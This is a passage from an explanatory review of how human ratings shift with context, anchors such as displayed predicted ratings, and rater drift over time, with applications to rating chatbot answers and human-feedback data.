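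Rank alone does not determine satisfaction with a salary either. In a theory called decision by sampling, satisfaction depends only on the salary's rank among those a person calls to mind. But when Birnbaum and Rouvere changed the highest and lowest salaries, the satisfaction curves changed in height and slope, which ranks do not explain. Of the six theories they compared, only range-frequency theory agreed with all the results.

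They also used the theory to estimate which salaries people had in mind while judging, and the estimates varied with the participants' own incomes. A strict rater's low offset may have a similar cause. Someone who has used an excellent chatbot for months may judge each response against the answers they remember from it as well as the rest of the batch, while a newcomer rating the same batch has no such memories to draw on.

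### Does a finer scale help?

Context effects can shrink as a scale gains categories. *Contextual and sequential effects on judgments of sweetness intensity* (Schifferstein and Frijters, 1992) reports that Parducci and Wedell showed this in 1986. With more categories, the ratings the same item gets in a mostly low set and in a mostly high set move closer together.

A 100-point scale does not always remove the effect of the other items. Mellers and Birnbaum mention that Parducci found only a small effect on such a scale when he used five different items and varied how often each one appeared, but their own experiment with eleven dot patterns found a large effect. The larger number of patterns may explain this, since Parducci also found that the effect grows with the number of different items.

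Schifferstein and Frijters tried a scale without categories. Twenty-four students each tasted 50 samples of sugar solution in five strengths. They rated sweetness on a seven-point scale in one half of the session and by marking a 150-millimetre line in the other. For some students, the weakest solution came up 11 times in every 25 samples and the strongest only once. The other students had the reverse.

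Students who tasted mostly weak solutions rated the same solution as sweeter than other students did, and the effect was about as large on the line scale as on the seven-point scale. This happened even though all the students tasted plain water and a very sweet solution, at the start and again halfway through, as examples of the two ends of the scale. Range-frequency theory predicts this, because fixing the ends holds the range steady but still lets a solution's rank change.

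Results for line scales are mixed. Schifferstein and Frijters cite unpublished work by Anderson and Leon in which ratings of crimes and vegetables on a 200-millimetre line showed no context effect. They also cite an unpublished sweetness experiment by Vollmecke in which the effect on a line was as large as on nine categories. A finer scale may therefore reduce the effect, but not reliably.

The rest of the set still affects people's answers when they choose their own numbers. Mellers and Birnbaum asked 363 students to say how dark each pattern was compared with a standard worth 100, using any numbers they liked. The set influenced these estimates in much the same way as it influenced ratings. Students also gave much higher numbers when the largest example in the instructions was 900 than when it was 300.

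Small influences from one item to the next don't seem to add up to the whole context effect. Schifferstein and Frijters gave another 30 people all five strengths equally often. These people rated a sample slightly less sweet after a strong one, but samples further back had no significant influence. In a set of mostly weak solutions, this contrast would push ratings in the observed direction, but it was small compared with the context effect. Schifferstein and Frijters suggest that people form their idea of the set early in the session, whereas trial-to-trial effects continue throughout.

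### When one kind of item becomes rare

In these experiments, the mix of items stayed the same throughout. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) changed it partway in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Participants saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. After the first 200, blue dots became rare for some participants. By the end, these participants were calling dots blue that they had not called blue at the start. Those who saw as many blue dots as before did not change their judgements. Levari and colleagues call this widening of a category "prevalence-induced concept change".

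The effect is hard to suppress. It appeared even when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, told them to be consistent, or also offered them money for consistency. It appeared whether the change was sudden or gradual. When blue dots became more common instead, people became less likely to call a given dot blue.

Studies using faces and research proposals found similar results. In one, participants judged whether each of 800 faces was threatening. In another, participants acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Someone who approves or rejects chatbot answers might likewise reject more borderline answers after training has removed the worst.

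Range-frequency theory predicts the shift if people say "blue" whenever J exceeds 0.5. Let the colours run from 0 (very purple) to 1 (very blue). If the dots cover this line evenly, F equals R and the boundary lies at 0.5. Now suppose that only one dot in ten comes from the blue half, with the dots still evenly spaced within each half. A dot at position *x* in the purple half outranks a share of 1.8*x* of all dots, because nine tenths of them lie between 0 and 0.5. With w = 0.5, the boundary is where

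0.5*x* + 0.5 × 1.8*x* = 0.5

which gives *x* ≈ 0.36. People would now call the dots between 0.36 and 0.5 blue. About 36 percent of all dots would get that name, although only 10 percent come from the blue half.

Levari himself took up this explanation in a 2022 article, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*. Contrast with the previous item could also contribute, because once blue dots are rare, almost every dot follows a purple one.

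In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025), Mühlbauer criticises the original study for ignoring that people draw the line between colours in different places, and for not relating its results to existing theories of category shifts. Two new experiments with carefully selected colours reproduced the shift. Its size and time course could be predicted by both range-frequency theory and criterion-setting theory, in which people keep readjusting the boundary, so the shift alone does not show which process produces it.

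The effect extends to judgements of people's bodies. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (Dolan, 2022) describes an experiment by Sean Devine and colleagues in which women changed what they considered a normal weight when thin bodies were overrepresented.

A category does not always widen when its members become rare. People searching a display for a target miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) write that some findings suggest the widening of categories depends on social context. Depending on the task, moderators who see less harmful content might broaden their idea of what is harmful, or they might start to overlook harmful content.

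### Does the impression change too?

Levari and colleagues write that purple dots "began to look blue", which would mean that people's impression of the dots changed. Their data cannot confirm this, because someone who presses the key for "blue" may see the dot exactly as before and have only moved the boundary between blue and purple.

Mellers and Birnbaum's experiment with pairs of dot patterns is still the best evidence that only the response function changes. Their model also fitted the answers of judges who estimated ratios of darkness instead of differences, and it left only about half a percent of the systematic variation in the judgements unexplained. Schifferstein and Frijters adopt the same interpretation for taste, and cite work by Riskey that rules out sensory adaptation, a temporary dulling of taste, as the cause.

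This evidence concerns judgements of a single quality. Mellers and Birnbaum found a shift in people's impressions of dot patterns and circles. Their explanation is that people judge how dark a pattern is relative to the other patterns and how large a circle is relative to the other circles. One of their everyday examples is deciding whether a salary is fair pay for a job.

Rating a chatbot answer overall may require something similar, because the rater has to weigh accuracy against tone. If all the answers in a batch are about equally accurate, small differences in accuracy could count as much as large differences in tone. The set would then change how the rater ranks the answers, and correcting for the rater's offset and slope could not restore the original order.

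Mühlbauer's colour experiments raise doubts even for a single quality. In a further task, people judged how similar colours were, without having to label them blue or purple. One condition had equal numbers of colours from each category, while in the other 90 percent came from one category. Mühlbauer used the answers to make a map for each condition, with similar colours close together. The distances between colours differed between the two maps.

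A shift in the boundary between "blue" and "purple" does not readily explain this, since people did not have to use either word in the task. But a judgement of similarity is also a response, and people who see mostly blues may learn to attend to small differences among them without seeing any single blue differently. The set may also affect judgements of colours and dot patterns differently. Mellers and Birnbaum's experiment is still the more detailed test for a single quality, but its result no longer justifies the general claim that the set does not change impressions.

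## Anchoring: how a number seen first pulls the rating

Ratings can also shift because the rater has just considered a number, even when the set of items stays the same. A film website may display a viewer's predicted rating, or an annotation tool may open with its slider at 7. Psychologists call such a number an anchor when people's judgements move towards it.

### The two-question experiment

In most anchoring experiments, people answer two questions about the same quantity. In an example from *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), they first say whether the Eiffel Tower is higher or lower than 800 metres, then estimate its height in metres. People who first considered 800 metres give higher estimates on average than people who first considered 100. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the effect famous in 1974 with anchors from a wheel of fortune, which were unrelated to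 the right answer.

To compare experiments that use different units, we can divide the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

pull = (average estimate after high anchor − average estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The pull is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if they simply repeat it.

Anchoring differs from a context effect because the number does not have to come from another item. Students who rated misdeeds more leniently when the list was grave had read about worse misdeeds, whereas a wheel of fortune supplies only a number. Survey researchers also call the labelled ends of a scale "anchors", but those labels are part of the question and tell people what the answers mean. Anchoring is harder to distinguish from sequential effects, since a rater's own last answer is also a number they considered before giving the next one.

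### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust it, but stop too early. Suppose someone thinks the Eiffel Tower could be anywhere from 250 to 450 metres tall. They would adjust an anchor of 800 metres down to 450, and an anchor of 100 metres up to 250. Their beliefs about the tower are the same in both cases, and the anchor only determines which end of the plausible range they report.

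Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, express this as a formula:

adjustment after time t = step size × number of steps completed by time t

A person who starts at an anchor of 800 metres and lowers their estimate by 50 metres each second will reach 600 after four seconds and 450 after seven. If they have to answer after four seconds, their estimate will be closer to the anchor than if they had seven. So if insufficient adjustment causes anchoring, the effect should be stronger under time pressure.

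Strack and Mussweiler's selective accessibility model (1997) explains anchoring mainly through memory. To decide whether the tower is higher or lower than 800 metres, people consider whether it could be 800 metres high, and they recall facts that fit a very tall tower. These facts still come to mind easily when people estimate the height, so their belief about the height has changed. Because the facts concern this particular tower, the effect should survive unrelated questions in between, and comparing some other object with 800 metres should have little effect on the estimate.

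According to the scale distortion theory of Frederick and Mochon (2012), the anchor changes how large other numbers seem. After someone has considered 800 metres, 300 metres seems short, so they need a higher number to express the height they have in mind. The anchor shifts the response function, which turns impressions into numbers, without changing the impression itself. Any number on the same scale should have this effect, whatever object it describes, but only until the person considers another number on that scale.

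### The raccoon and the giraffe

Frederick and Mochon asked people to estimate the weight of a giraffe. A control group put it at 1,254 pounds. People who had first estimated the weight of a raccoon in pounds put the giraffe at 709 pounds, 43 percent lower. A third group, who had first judged the raccoon on a seven-point scale, put the giraffe at 1,265 pounds.

The last two groups had both just thought about a raccoon. If that had changed what people believed about giraffes, both groups should have given lower estimates, but only the group that had used pounds did. Frederick and Mochon therefore argue that people still thought of the giraffe as just as heavy, but that 1,254 pounds seemed too large after a number as small as a raccoon's weight.

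Bahník describes two more of their findings that fit this account. When people compared an anchor with the price of a GPS device, the anchor influenced their estimate of a camera's price about as much as when they compared it with the camera's own price. This is hard to explain by selective accessibility, because facts about GPS devices are of little use in judging a camera's price. The second finding is that comparing the target with another object, instead of a number, did not shift people's later estimates.

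These results show that the number matters more than the thoughts that come with it, but they do not rule out insufficient adjustment. Someone who has just written "20 pounds" for a raccoon could start the next estimate from 20 and adjust upwards too little, while someone who has ticked a 2 on a seven-point scale has no number of pounds to start from.

### Twelve questions later

Bahník tested whether an anchor still affects estimates after people have used the same scale for other things. In Prague, 512 people compared each of thirteen objects with a random number between 1 and 1,000 metres, which they generated themselves on a kind of slot machine. After all thirteen comparisons, they estimated the size of each object in metres, in the same order, so twelve other questions about metres always came between an anchor and its estimate.

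The anchors still had a strong effect. Moving from the lowest possible anchor to the highest raised the estimate by 234 metres, a pull of about 0.23, and the effect appeared for all thirteen objects. The previous estimate had much less effect. When it was 1,000 metres higher, the next one was only about 35 metres higher, and even this might only reflect people's tendency to give similar answers in succession. If anchors worked by distorting the scale, the previous estimate should have mattered most, because it was the last use of the scale.

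Bahník considers several ways to defend scale distortion. People might have formed their estimates during the comparison, while the scale was distorted, and remembered them. But then it should matter which object they compared with the anchor, and the camera result contradicts this. They might instead have remembered the anchor itself, which distorted the scale again when they recalled it. Or they might have treated each object as having its own scale. That seems unlikely for the Eiffel Tower, the Burj Khalifa and the pyramid of Cheops, since people judged all three heights in metres. Separate scales would also leave the theory with little to explain.

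The preceding estimate had a much weaker effect here than in the giraffe experiment. One reason may be that people in Prague had used the metre scale many times, so no single number was their only reference point on it. Raters who score hundreds of answers are in a similar position, so one earlier number probably distorts their ratings less than the giraffe result suggests.

### Less time to adjust

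Röseler and colleagues tested the prediction about time pressure in four experiments with 898 people in total. They preregistered all four, meaning they publicly committed to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data.

In the first experiment, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. For each river, they saw a hint that the true length was above or below an anchor, which was half or double the true length. Estimates were on average 1,567 kilometres higher after high anchors than after low ones, for rivers of about the same length. A two-minute limit halved the time people took but did not reliably strengthen anchoring. The gap between estimates after high and low anchors was 1,629 kilometres with the limit and 1,507 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 368 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as how fast a house cat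 can run. Anchoring was again strong, and a seven-second limit made no difference to it.

Typing a number takes several seconds, so Röseler and colleagues also tried quicker ways of responding. In one experiment, 290 people judged the distance between two cities by clicking on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 kilometres, with the anchor marked on it. The time available ranged from 4 to 22 seconds and had no effect, though everyone could click only in the last two seconds. Estimates moved away from the anchor, an effect called contrast, and were about 56 kilometres lower when the anchor was 100 kilometres higher. Röseler and colleagues suggest that people moved so far from the anchor that they passed the true value.

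Some of the contrast may have a simpler explanation, which is that people used the hints to guess sensibly on a line with fixed ends. For two cities 500 kilometres apart, people were told either that the distance was more than 300 or that it was less than 700. Someone who knew nothing else and clicked in the middle of the remaining part of the line would choose 800 after the low anchor and 350 after the high one. For cities about this far apart, the actual averages were roughly 660 and 490, each between the corresponding guess and the true distance.

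In the remaining experiment, people looked at a grid of letters for two seconds and then chose between the true number of b's and a wrong number closer to the anchor. Neither the anchor nor a one-second limit had a significant effect. Only 60 people took part instead of the planned 100, and the differences went in the expected direction, so the result is only weak evidence that anchoring disappears when people choose between two options.

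Across the four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Röseler and colleagues had expected an effect equivalent to about 0.24 for the river experiment. The results do not rule out a very small effect, or adjustment that finishes within a fraction of a second.

### What is left of the explanations

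The clearest prediction of insufficient adjustment, that extra time reduces anchoring, has failed. Röseler and colleagues still think some adjustment model is the field's best hope, and suggest that people may move back and forth instead of only away from the anchor. This would explain why extra time doesn't help, but it also means researchers can no longer use time pressure to test the model.

Bahník's results fit easily with selective accessibility, since facts recalled during the comparison could still be in mind twelve questions later. But Röseler and colleagues regard that model as falsified, citing work by Harris and colleagues (2019) and another paper by Bahník, which reports that anchors do not bring to mind examples associated with their value. Scale distortion remains the best explanation of why an estimate for one animal affects the estimate for another, but it seems to contribute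 little to the standard two-question effect.

People may also stay close to an anchor because a large move away from it feels extreme. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, asked people to predict the total score of basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. The last digit of each person's phone number determined how far they could depart from the expert. Of those who could move by at most 6 points, 44 percent moved the full 6, while 57 percent of those who could move by up to 15 moved by at least 6. To test whether the limits themselves had served as anchors, Lewis and colleagues ran a further experiment in which everyone saw the same row of numbers and only the buttons under the forbidden ones were removed, and the effect remained. The influence of a suggested rating may therefore depend partly on how far the scale lets raters depart from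 it.

Anchoring probably has more than one cause, but it seems to require that people consider the number. Bahník notes that studies supporting "numeric priming", in which merely coming across a number shifts people's estimates, tend not to replicate. One study found that numbers flashed too briefly to notice shifted people's price estimates under time pressure, but Röseler and colleagues report that a later attempt did not reproduce this.

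### Predicted ratings on the screen

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, often display the rating they expect a user to give. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films. People were highly consistent when they saw no prediction. When the system displayed a "prediction" one point above or below their original rating, their new ratings tended to move in that direction. People rated towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate, although they could detect that a system was manipulating its predictions.

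These people had to remember how much they had liked a film, so the prediction may have filled gaps in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues removed this problem in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011) by showing 206 people the same episode of a little-known comedy in the laboratory. They told some viewers that the system predicted they would give it 1.5 stars out of 5 and told others that it predicted 4.5, though the system had calculated neither number. They also told some viewers that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

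| When the prediction appeared, and how | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, without reservation | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode, without reservation | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, as tentative | 2.83 | 3.08 |

Viewers who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. In the first row, the anchors are 3 stars apart and the ratings differ by 0.70 stars, so the pull is 0.23. The pull in Bahník's experiment happens to be the same, although the tasks have little in common.

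The low prediction lowered ratings by 0.44 stars compared with no prediction, while the high one raised them by 0.26, which was not significant. The low prediction was also further from 3.22, and most of the asymmetry that Adomavicius and colleagues describe disappears when each shift is divided by that distance. Ratings moved 26 percent of the way towards the low prediction and 20 percent of the way towards the high one.

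The tentative prediction had no significant effect, which Adomavicius and colleagues take as evidence that people respond to more than the number itself. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because the smaller effect could be due to chance. The difference in ratings between high and low predictions fell from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, but with about 30 people in each group, this reduction of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.35.

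In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues draw on three experiments, including one with jokes, and again conclude that the perceived reliability of the system matters. They also found that people's ratings move in proportion to the distortion in the displayed rating. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius et al., 2019), none of seven ways of presenting the predicted rating removed the bias completely.

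Because the system learns from the ratings it has influenced, it can also appear more accurate than it is. If the effect is linear, a rating lies a fixed fraction k of the way from the person's own rating to the displayed one:

rating given = own rating + k × (displayed rating − own rating)

displayed rating − rating given = (1 − k) × (displayed rating − own rating)

Suppose an annotation tool displayed a reward model's score of 8 next to a chatbot answer that the rater would otherwise have given a 6. With k = 0.23, the rater would give about 6.5. The reward model's error would then appear to be 1.5 points instead of 2, and the next version of the model would be trained on a rating that the current version's score had raised.

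### Sliders and other people's ratings

The starting position of a slider may influence ratings even when the slider shows no number there. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, had 246 people rate the quality of imaginary products by moving a slider. They earned more the closer they came to the true quality, which was equally likely to be at any point within a marked interval. The best answer was therefore always the middle of the interval.

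The slider started at the top of the scale for some people and at the bottom for others. A third group saw a suggested rating equal to their group's average from the previous round, which was useless because each round used a new interval. People who started without a suggestion rated too high by 2.7 percent of the interval's width. The figure was 5.8 percent when the slider started at the top, 4.9 percent when it started at the bottom, and 6.9 percent with the group average.

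Ratings from the high and low starting positions differed by only about 1 percent of the interval's width, so by the usual test of anchoring, which compares high anchors with low ones, the starting position had practically no effect. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf instead conclude that high anchors inflate ratings and low ones have no effect, because only the high starting position and the group average differed significantly from no suggestion. The result could also mean that any preset position raises ratings a little. The marked interval left people little room for uncertainty, and a slider for an opinion about a chatbot answer has no such interval.

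The group average gives clearer evidence, because it varied from round to round. Ratings moved about 10 percent of the way towards it when it was above the middle of the interval, but did not move significantly when it was below. People said they trusted the group average more than the fixed starting positions, although it was just as uninformative.

Outside the laboratory, other people's ratings usually contain information. A reviewer who sees that hundreds of guests gave a hotel five stars may reasonably conclude that their own bad night was unusual. The hotel's quality also affects every review, so a resemblance between later reviews and earlier ones doesn't prove that the later ones are biased. To isolate anchoring, an experimenter has to choose the displayed ratings at random, as in the comedy experiment.

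Anchoring results are less consistent for subjective values than for facts such as heights and distances. An influential study by Ariely and colleagues (2003) found that anchors strongly affected how much people would pay for goods, but Oezcelik and Tolksdorf cite several later experiments that found only weak effects. Yoon and Fong (2019), however, found that anchors still affected such valuations after eight weeks.

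### A changed opinion or a changed scale?

If a displayed 4.5 raises someone's rating of a comedy from 3.2 to 3.5, we cannot tell from the rating alone whether their opinion changed or only their use of the scale. In the working model with a slope of 1, raising the offset by 0.3 gives the same rating as raising the impression by 0.3.

The giraffe experiment did not depend on knowing what a giraffe weighs to separate them. Frederick and Mochon varied the scale on which people judged the raccoon and observed whether the effect carried over to the giraffe. An experimenter can do something similar with liking, even though liking has no outside unit like the pound.

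One test is to show people a prediction for one comedy and then have them rate a different one. If the prediction has distorted how they use the scale, the second comedy's rating should move as well. Another test is to show the prediction and then ask for a choice instead of a star rating, such as which of two comedies they would rather keep watching. If the prediction has changed only how they use the scale, their choice should stay the same.

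The two tests are more informative together because there is a third possibility. People may keep both their opinion and their scale but report a number closer to the prediction, either because they think the system has information they lack or because disagreeing feels extreme.

| What the displayed prediction changed | Star ratings of other comedies | Choices involving this comedy |
|---|---|---|
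| The use of the scale | change | stay the same |
| The opinion of this comedy | stay the same | change |
| Only the number reported for it | stay the same | stay the same |

The people who choose should be ones who have not already given a star rating, since they might otherwise choose whatever fits their rating. The second comedy should also be similar to the first. Mochon and Frederick (2013) found that people's estimate of a giraffe's weight changes after they estimate a raccoon's weight, but not after they estimate a tricycle's. So if the rating of a very different programme did not change, that would prove little.

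In the comedy experiment, viewers rated the episode only in stars, so its results cannot fill in this table. The prediction had about the same effect whether it appeared before or after the episode, so it could have shifted ratings without changing how people experienced the episode while watching. It could still have changed the evaluation they formed afterwards. Adomavicius and colleagues believe that people often construct their preferences only when someone asks for them. If so, some viewers had no settled impression before they saw the prediction, and it is unclear what it would mean for the prediction to have changed it.

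The distinction also determines how well a correction could work. A distorted scale affects everything a person rates at that moment, so estimating their current offset would capture much of the distortion. If displayed predictions change people's opinions, or only the numbers they report, each rating moves towards its own prediction, and no single offset for the rater can undo that.

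## Scale drift: how a rater's standard moves over time

Anchors and context effects depend on what the rater has just considered or on the rest of the set. A rater's standard can also change for good. When this scale drift happens, the offset and slope of the working model depend on the time *t*, while the impression of a given item stays the same:

rating at time *t* = offset(*t*) + slope(*t*) × impression + noise

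When the offset falls, the rater becomes more severe, and every item loses the same number of points. When the slope falls, the ratings move closer together, and the rater uses the ends of the scale less. For example, a rater might at first give 2, 5 and 8 to items with impressions of 2, 5 and 8. If the offset falls by 1, the ratings become 1, 4 and 7. If instead the slope halves and the offset rises to 2.5, they become 3.5, 5 and 6.5. The average is still 5, so checking only the rater's average would miss this change.

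A rater may also start to use different criteria, for instance giving more weight to originality and less to spelling. This changes the rater's impression of an item, so strictly it is not scale drift. It can also reverse the order of two items, which a change in offset or slope cannot do as long as the slope stays positive.

Research on examinations often uses "rater drift" more broadly. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) apply the term to changes in scoring between two occasions, whatever the cause. Their simulations are closer to the strict definition. They keep the quality of each response fixed and change how hard it is to get a high score, which resembles the offset, and how sharply scores separate good responses from poor ones, which resembles the slope.

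### The same essays a month later

Suppose a teacher marks thirty essays in March, each out of 20, and marks them again in April without looking at the old marks. The average mark rises from 12 to 13. Several things could explain the rise, even though the essays are the same.

The teacher may have adopted a looser standard, and now give a higher number to an essay they think no better than before. They may understand the subject better and notice good arguments they missed in March. Their taste may have changed, so that they enjoy a lively style that used to irritate them. Or they may have marked the essays in April together with work from a weaker class, which made the essays look better by comparison.

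To find out, the teacher could mark the essays again alongside the same essays as in March. The teacher could also choose the better essay in many pairs, in both March and April, and compare these choices with those of independent examiners.

| Explanation | Marks among the March neighbours | Choices between essays | Agreement with examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser standard | stay high | stay the same | stays the same |
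| Better understanding | stay high | change | improves |
| Changed taste | stay high | change | does not improve |
| Different neighbours | fall back | stay the same | stays the same |

Any two explanations differ in at least one column, but the tests can still give the wrong one. If the examiners share the teacher's new taste, the change in taste will look like better understanding. If the teacher comes to think better of all thirty essays equally, perhaps after learning how hard the question was, the choices will stay the same and the change in opinion will look like a looser standard.

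Choosing which essays to re-mark can also make it look as if the standard has drifted. If the teacher re-marks only the ten lowest-marked essays, their average will probably rise, because some of them got low marks in March by bad luck.

Donoghue and Sgammato illustrate this with an extreme example. Responses can score 1 or 2, and the second scoring gives either score with equal probability, whatever the first score was. If 50 of the 100 rescored responses originally had a 2, the average stays at 1.5. If 90 had a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, so the scorers seem stricter. If 20 had a 2, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5, so they seem more lenient. Donoghue and Sgammato avoid this error by comparing responses with the same original score. They also use a second scoring from the original occasion to show how much scores vary without drift.

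### What has to stay fixed

Without repeated items or some other point of comparison, nobody can tell drift from a change in the items. For any number *c* and any positive number *k*,

offset + slope × impression = (offset + *c* × slope) + (*k* × slope) × (impression − *c*) / *k*

The right-hand side describes a rater with a different offset, slope and impressions who reports exactly the same numbers. If *c* and *k* can differ from month to month, any series of ratings could come either from a rater who never drifts or from a drifting rater whose impressions keep the same average and spread. For example, if the average rating rises from 6 to 7 and the slope is 1, either the items have improved by a point or the offset has risen by a point. Collecting more ratings does not help, because both explanations fit every rating equally well.

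To detect drift, researchers have to hold something fixed. They can ask raters to score the same items again, as some developers do when they collect feedback for AI systems. They can also present items in random order, so that early and late items are equally good on average. Both methods rule out a change in the items, but the raters' impressions may still have changed. Researchers can also compare a rater with others who scored the same items, but this misses any drift that all the raters share.

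### Within a day

In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) examined how trained judges rate web pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft paid the judges by the hour and audited their work. The judges labelled pages on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", which Thomas and colleagues converted to scores from 0 to 100.

In several hundred thousand labels, the average score varied with the judge's local time, from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it. Scores were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and high in the morning and early afternoon. The pattern remained after adjusting for differences between judges, so it was not only due to different people working at night. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by at most a few points, so a new version could appear better only because judges rated its results at lunchtime and the old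 version's before dawn.

Drift in the strict sense is a lasting change, so a change that reverses every day does not count. Neither do the differences between days of the week, which ranged from 1.02 points below the mean to 1.22 above it. These differences also varied by country, with judges in the United States giving sharply higher scores at weekends and judges in Spain giving very low ones on Mondays.

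Scores also rose by 1.09 points an hour within a working session, which Thomas and colleagues define as a series of labels without a break of more than an hour. Successive scores became more alike too. In the working model, these changes would be a rising offset and a falling slope. The judges also worked faster as the session went on, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that tired judges assume a page is adequate instead of checking it thoroughly. If so, the judges' impressions have changed, because they are based on less information, and correcting the offset and slope could not supply what the judges missed.

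Scores rose during sessions in the working day but fell during sessions late at night, so fatigue alone cannot explain the rise. Mozer and colleagues found no drift in a task that took 10 to 15 minutes.

Thomas and colleagues also found that, across more than 300 million small tasks, judges' agreement with predetermined correct answers fell by 0.3 percent for each additional kind of task they did in a day. Because this measures accuracy, it does not show whether the judges became stricter or more lenient. Switching between kinds of task may not have caused the drop, since people who are doing badly at one task may move to another.

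All these effects are small compared with the differences between judges. In the session analysis, the judges' estimated starting levels ranged from 7 to 79 points, and even the middle half spanned 13 points.

In April 2021, one of Bing's daily quality scores fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight, although it usually varied by about 0.1. Thomas and colleagues knew of no change to the search engine that could explain the drop. When they collected new labels, the score returned to normal, so the judging must have caused it. The largest changes came mostly from countries where many people had just begun observing a religious festival. Tiredness or hunger is a plausible explanation, but nobody interviewed the judges.

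Repeated items can also reveal slower changes. Thomas and colleagues cite work by Scholer and colleagues in which judges unknowingly saw near-identical copies of a document and labeled the second copy differently 15 to 24 percent of the time. Noise alone could cause this, but it would not explain why disagreement increased with the time between copies in some collections. The judges may have forgotten the guidelines or changed their view of what was relevant.

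The same method works for recorded performances. Yeates, Moult and colleagues, in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of Contrast and Sequence effects in OSCEs*, studied a practical examination for medical students. Earlier studies of such examinations had found scores rising over the session in one case and falling in another, but these scores came from live students, who might themselves have got better or worse.

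Yeates and colleagues had 38 examiners score videos of students in between live candidates. Some examiners saw a given video among their first eight performances, and others saw it later. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when examiners saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late. Almost a quarter of the performances in the examination were close enough to the pass mark for a difference of this size to change the result.

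Scores for live students and videos together fell by only 0.06 points per place in the sequence, and the decline was not significant. Over eight places, it would add up to about half a point, well below the 1.3-point difference between early and late videos. Yeates and colleagues think differences between candidates may have hidden the effect, and they call their finding somewhat tentative. The examiners also knew which performances were videos, although it is hard to see why this would lower only the later scores.

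### Over weeks of marking

Marking a large written examination can take weeks. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) reviews how markers' severity changes during this time. In a study by Congdon and McQueen (2000), ten raters spent a week marking the writing of 8,285 primary-school pupils, and nine became more severe while one became more lenient. Pinot de Moira and colleagues (2002) found that 78 markers of an English test were slightly more severe at the end of several weeks than at the beginning. In clinical and essay examinations, Lunz and Stahl (1990) found that severity peaked in the second or third half-day and then fell.

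In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) found no common direction of drift among markers of England's national curriculum tests, but individual markers' severity varied a great deal. A stable group average can therefore hide large changes in individual markers.

Changes in a rater's standard are often temporary. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, examined 101 raters of a literature examination, who all scored the same 28 check essays. Only a small proportion became significantly more severe or more lenient, usually at a single check. Some raters also changed in accuracy, and others in how they used the categories of the scale. Measuring only average severity could miss both of these changes.

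A change in severity can also make marks more accurate. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report from the University of Bristol, compares markers of a school writing test with a panel of experts. On the shorter writing task, new markers' scores began an average of 0.9 of a mark below the experts', and experienced markers' 0.4 below. By the fifth check, the new markers' scores had risen half a mark closer to the experts', and the experienced markers' a quarter of a mark closer. However, the markers knew that these essays were checks and that they could lose their jobs if they did badly, so their ordinary marking may have changed differently.

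Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that essay raters drifted towards the group's mean over five scoring periods. This makes their ratings more alike but not necessarily more accurate, because the whole group may be too severe or too lenient.

Baird and colleagues analysed three years of geography and psychology examinations. They found no evidence that markers' severity changed while they marked a given year's papers. From one year to the next, markers' severity was moderately correlated in geography, but the correlation in psychology was not significant. They caution that markers differed little in severity, so a strong correlation was unlikely.

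A correction for a rater's severity can become outdated if that severity changes. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) studied such corrections in the clinical skills part of the United States medical licensing examination in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*. They found that the corrections can become much less useful over months, and in some cases counterproductive.

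Suppose a rater scores 1 point too low in January, and the examination board adds 1 point to all of that rater's later scores. If the rater is only 0.4 points too severe by June, the corrected scores will be 0.6 points too high, a larger error than the 0.4 points without the correction. A fixed correction makes scores less accurate once the rater's severity has fallen below half its original level.

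### Over years

Raters who return each year may not keep the same standard. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the written paper of a national examination in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, which made them difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one year to the next.

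Drift may still have little effect on final results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that mathematics scoring was fairly stable over successive administrations of a large testing programme. Scorers became slightly more severe on short English answers. On essays, they became more severe on some traits and more lenient on others. Overall, drift changed students' results by less than one point on scales spanning hundreds of points.

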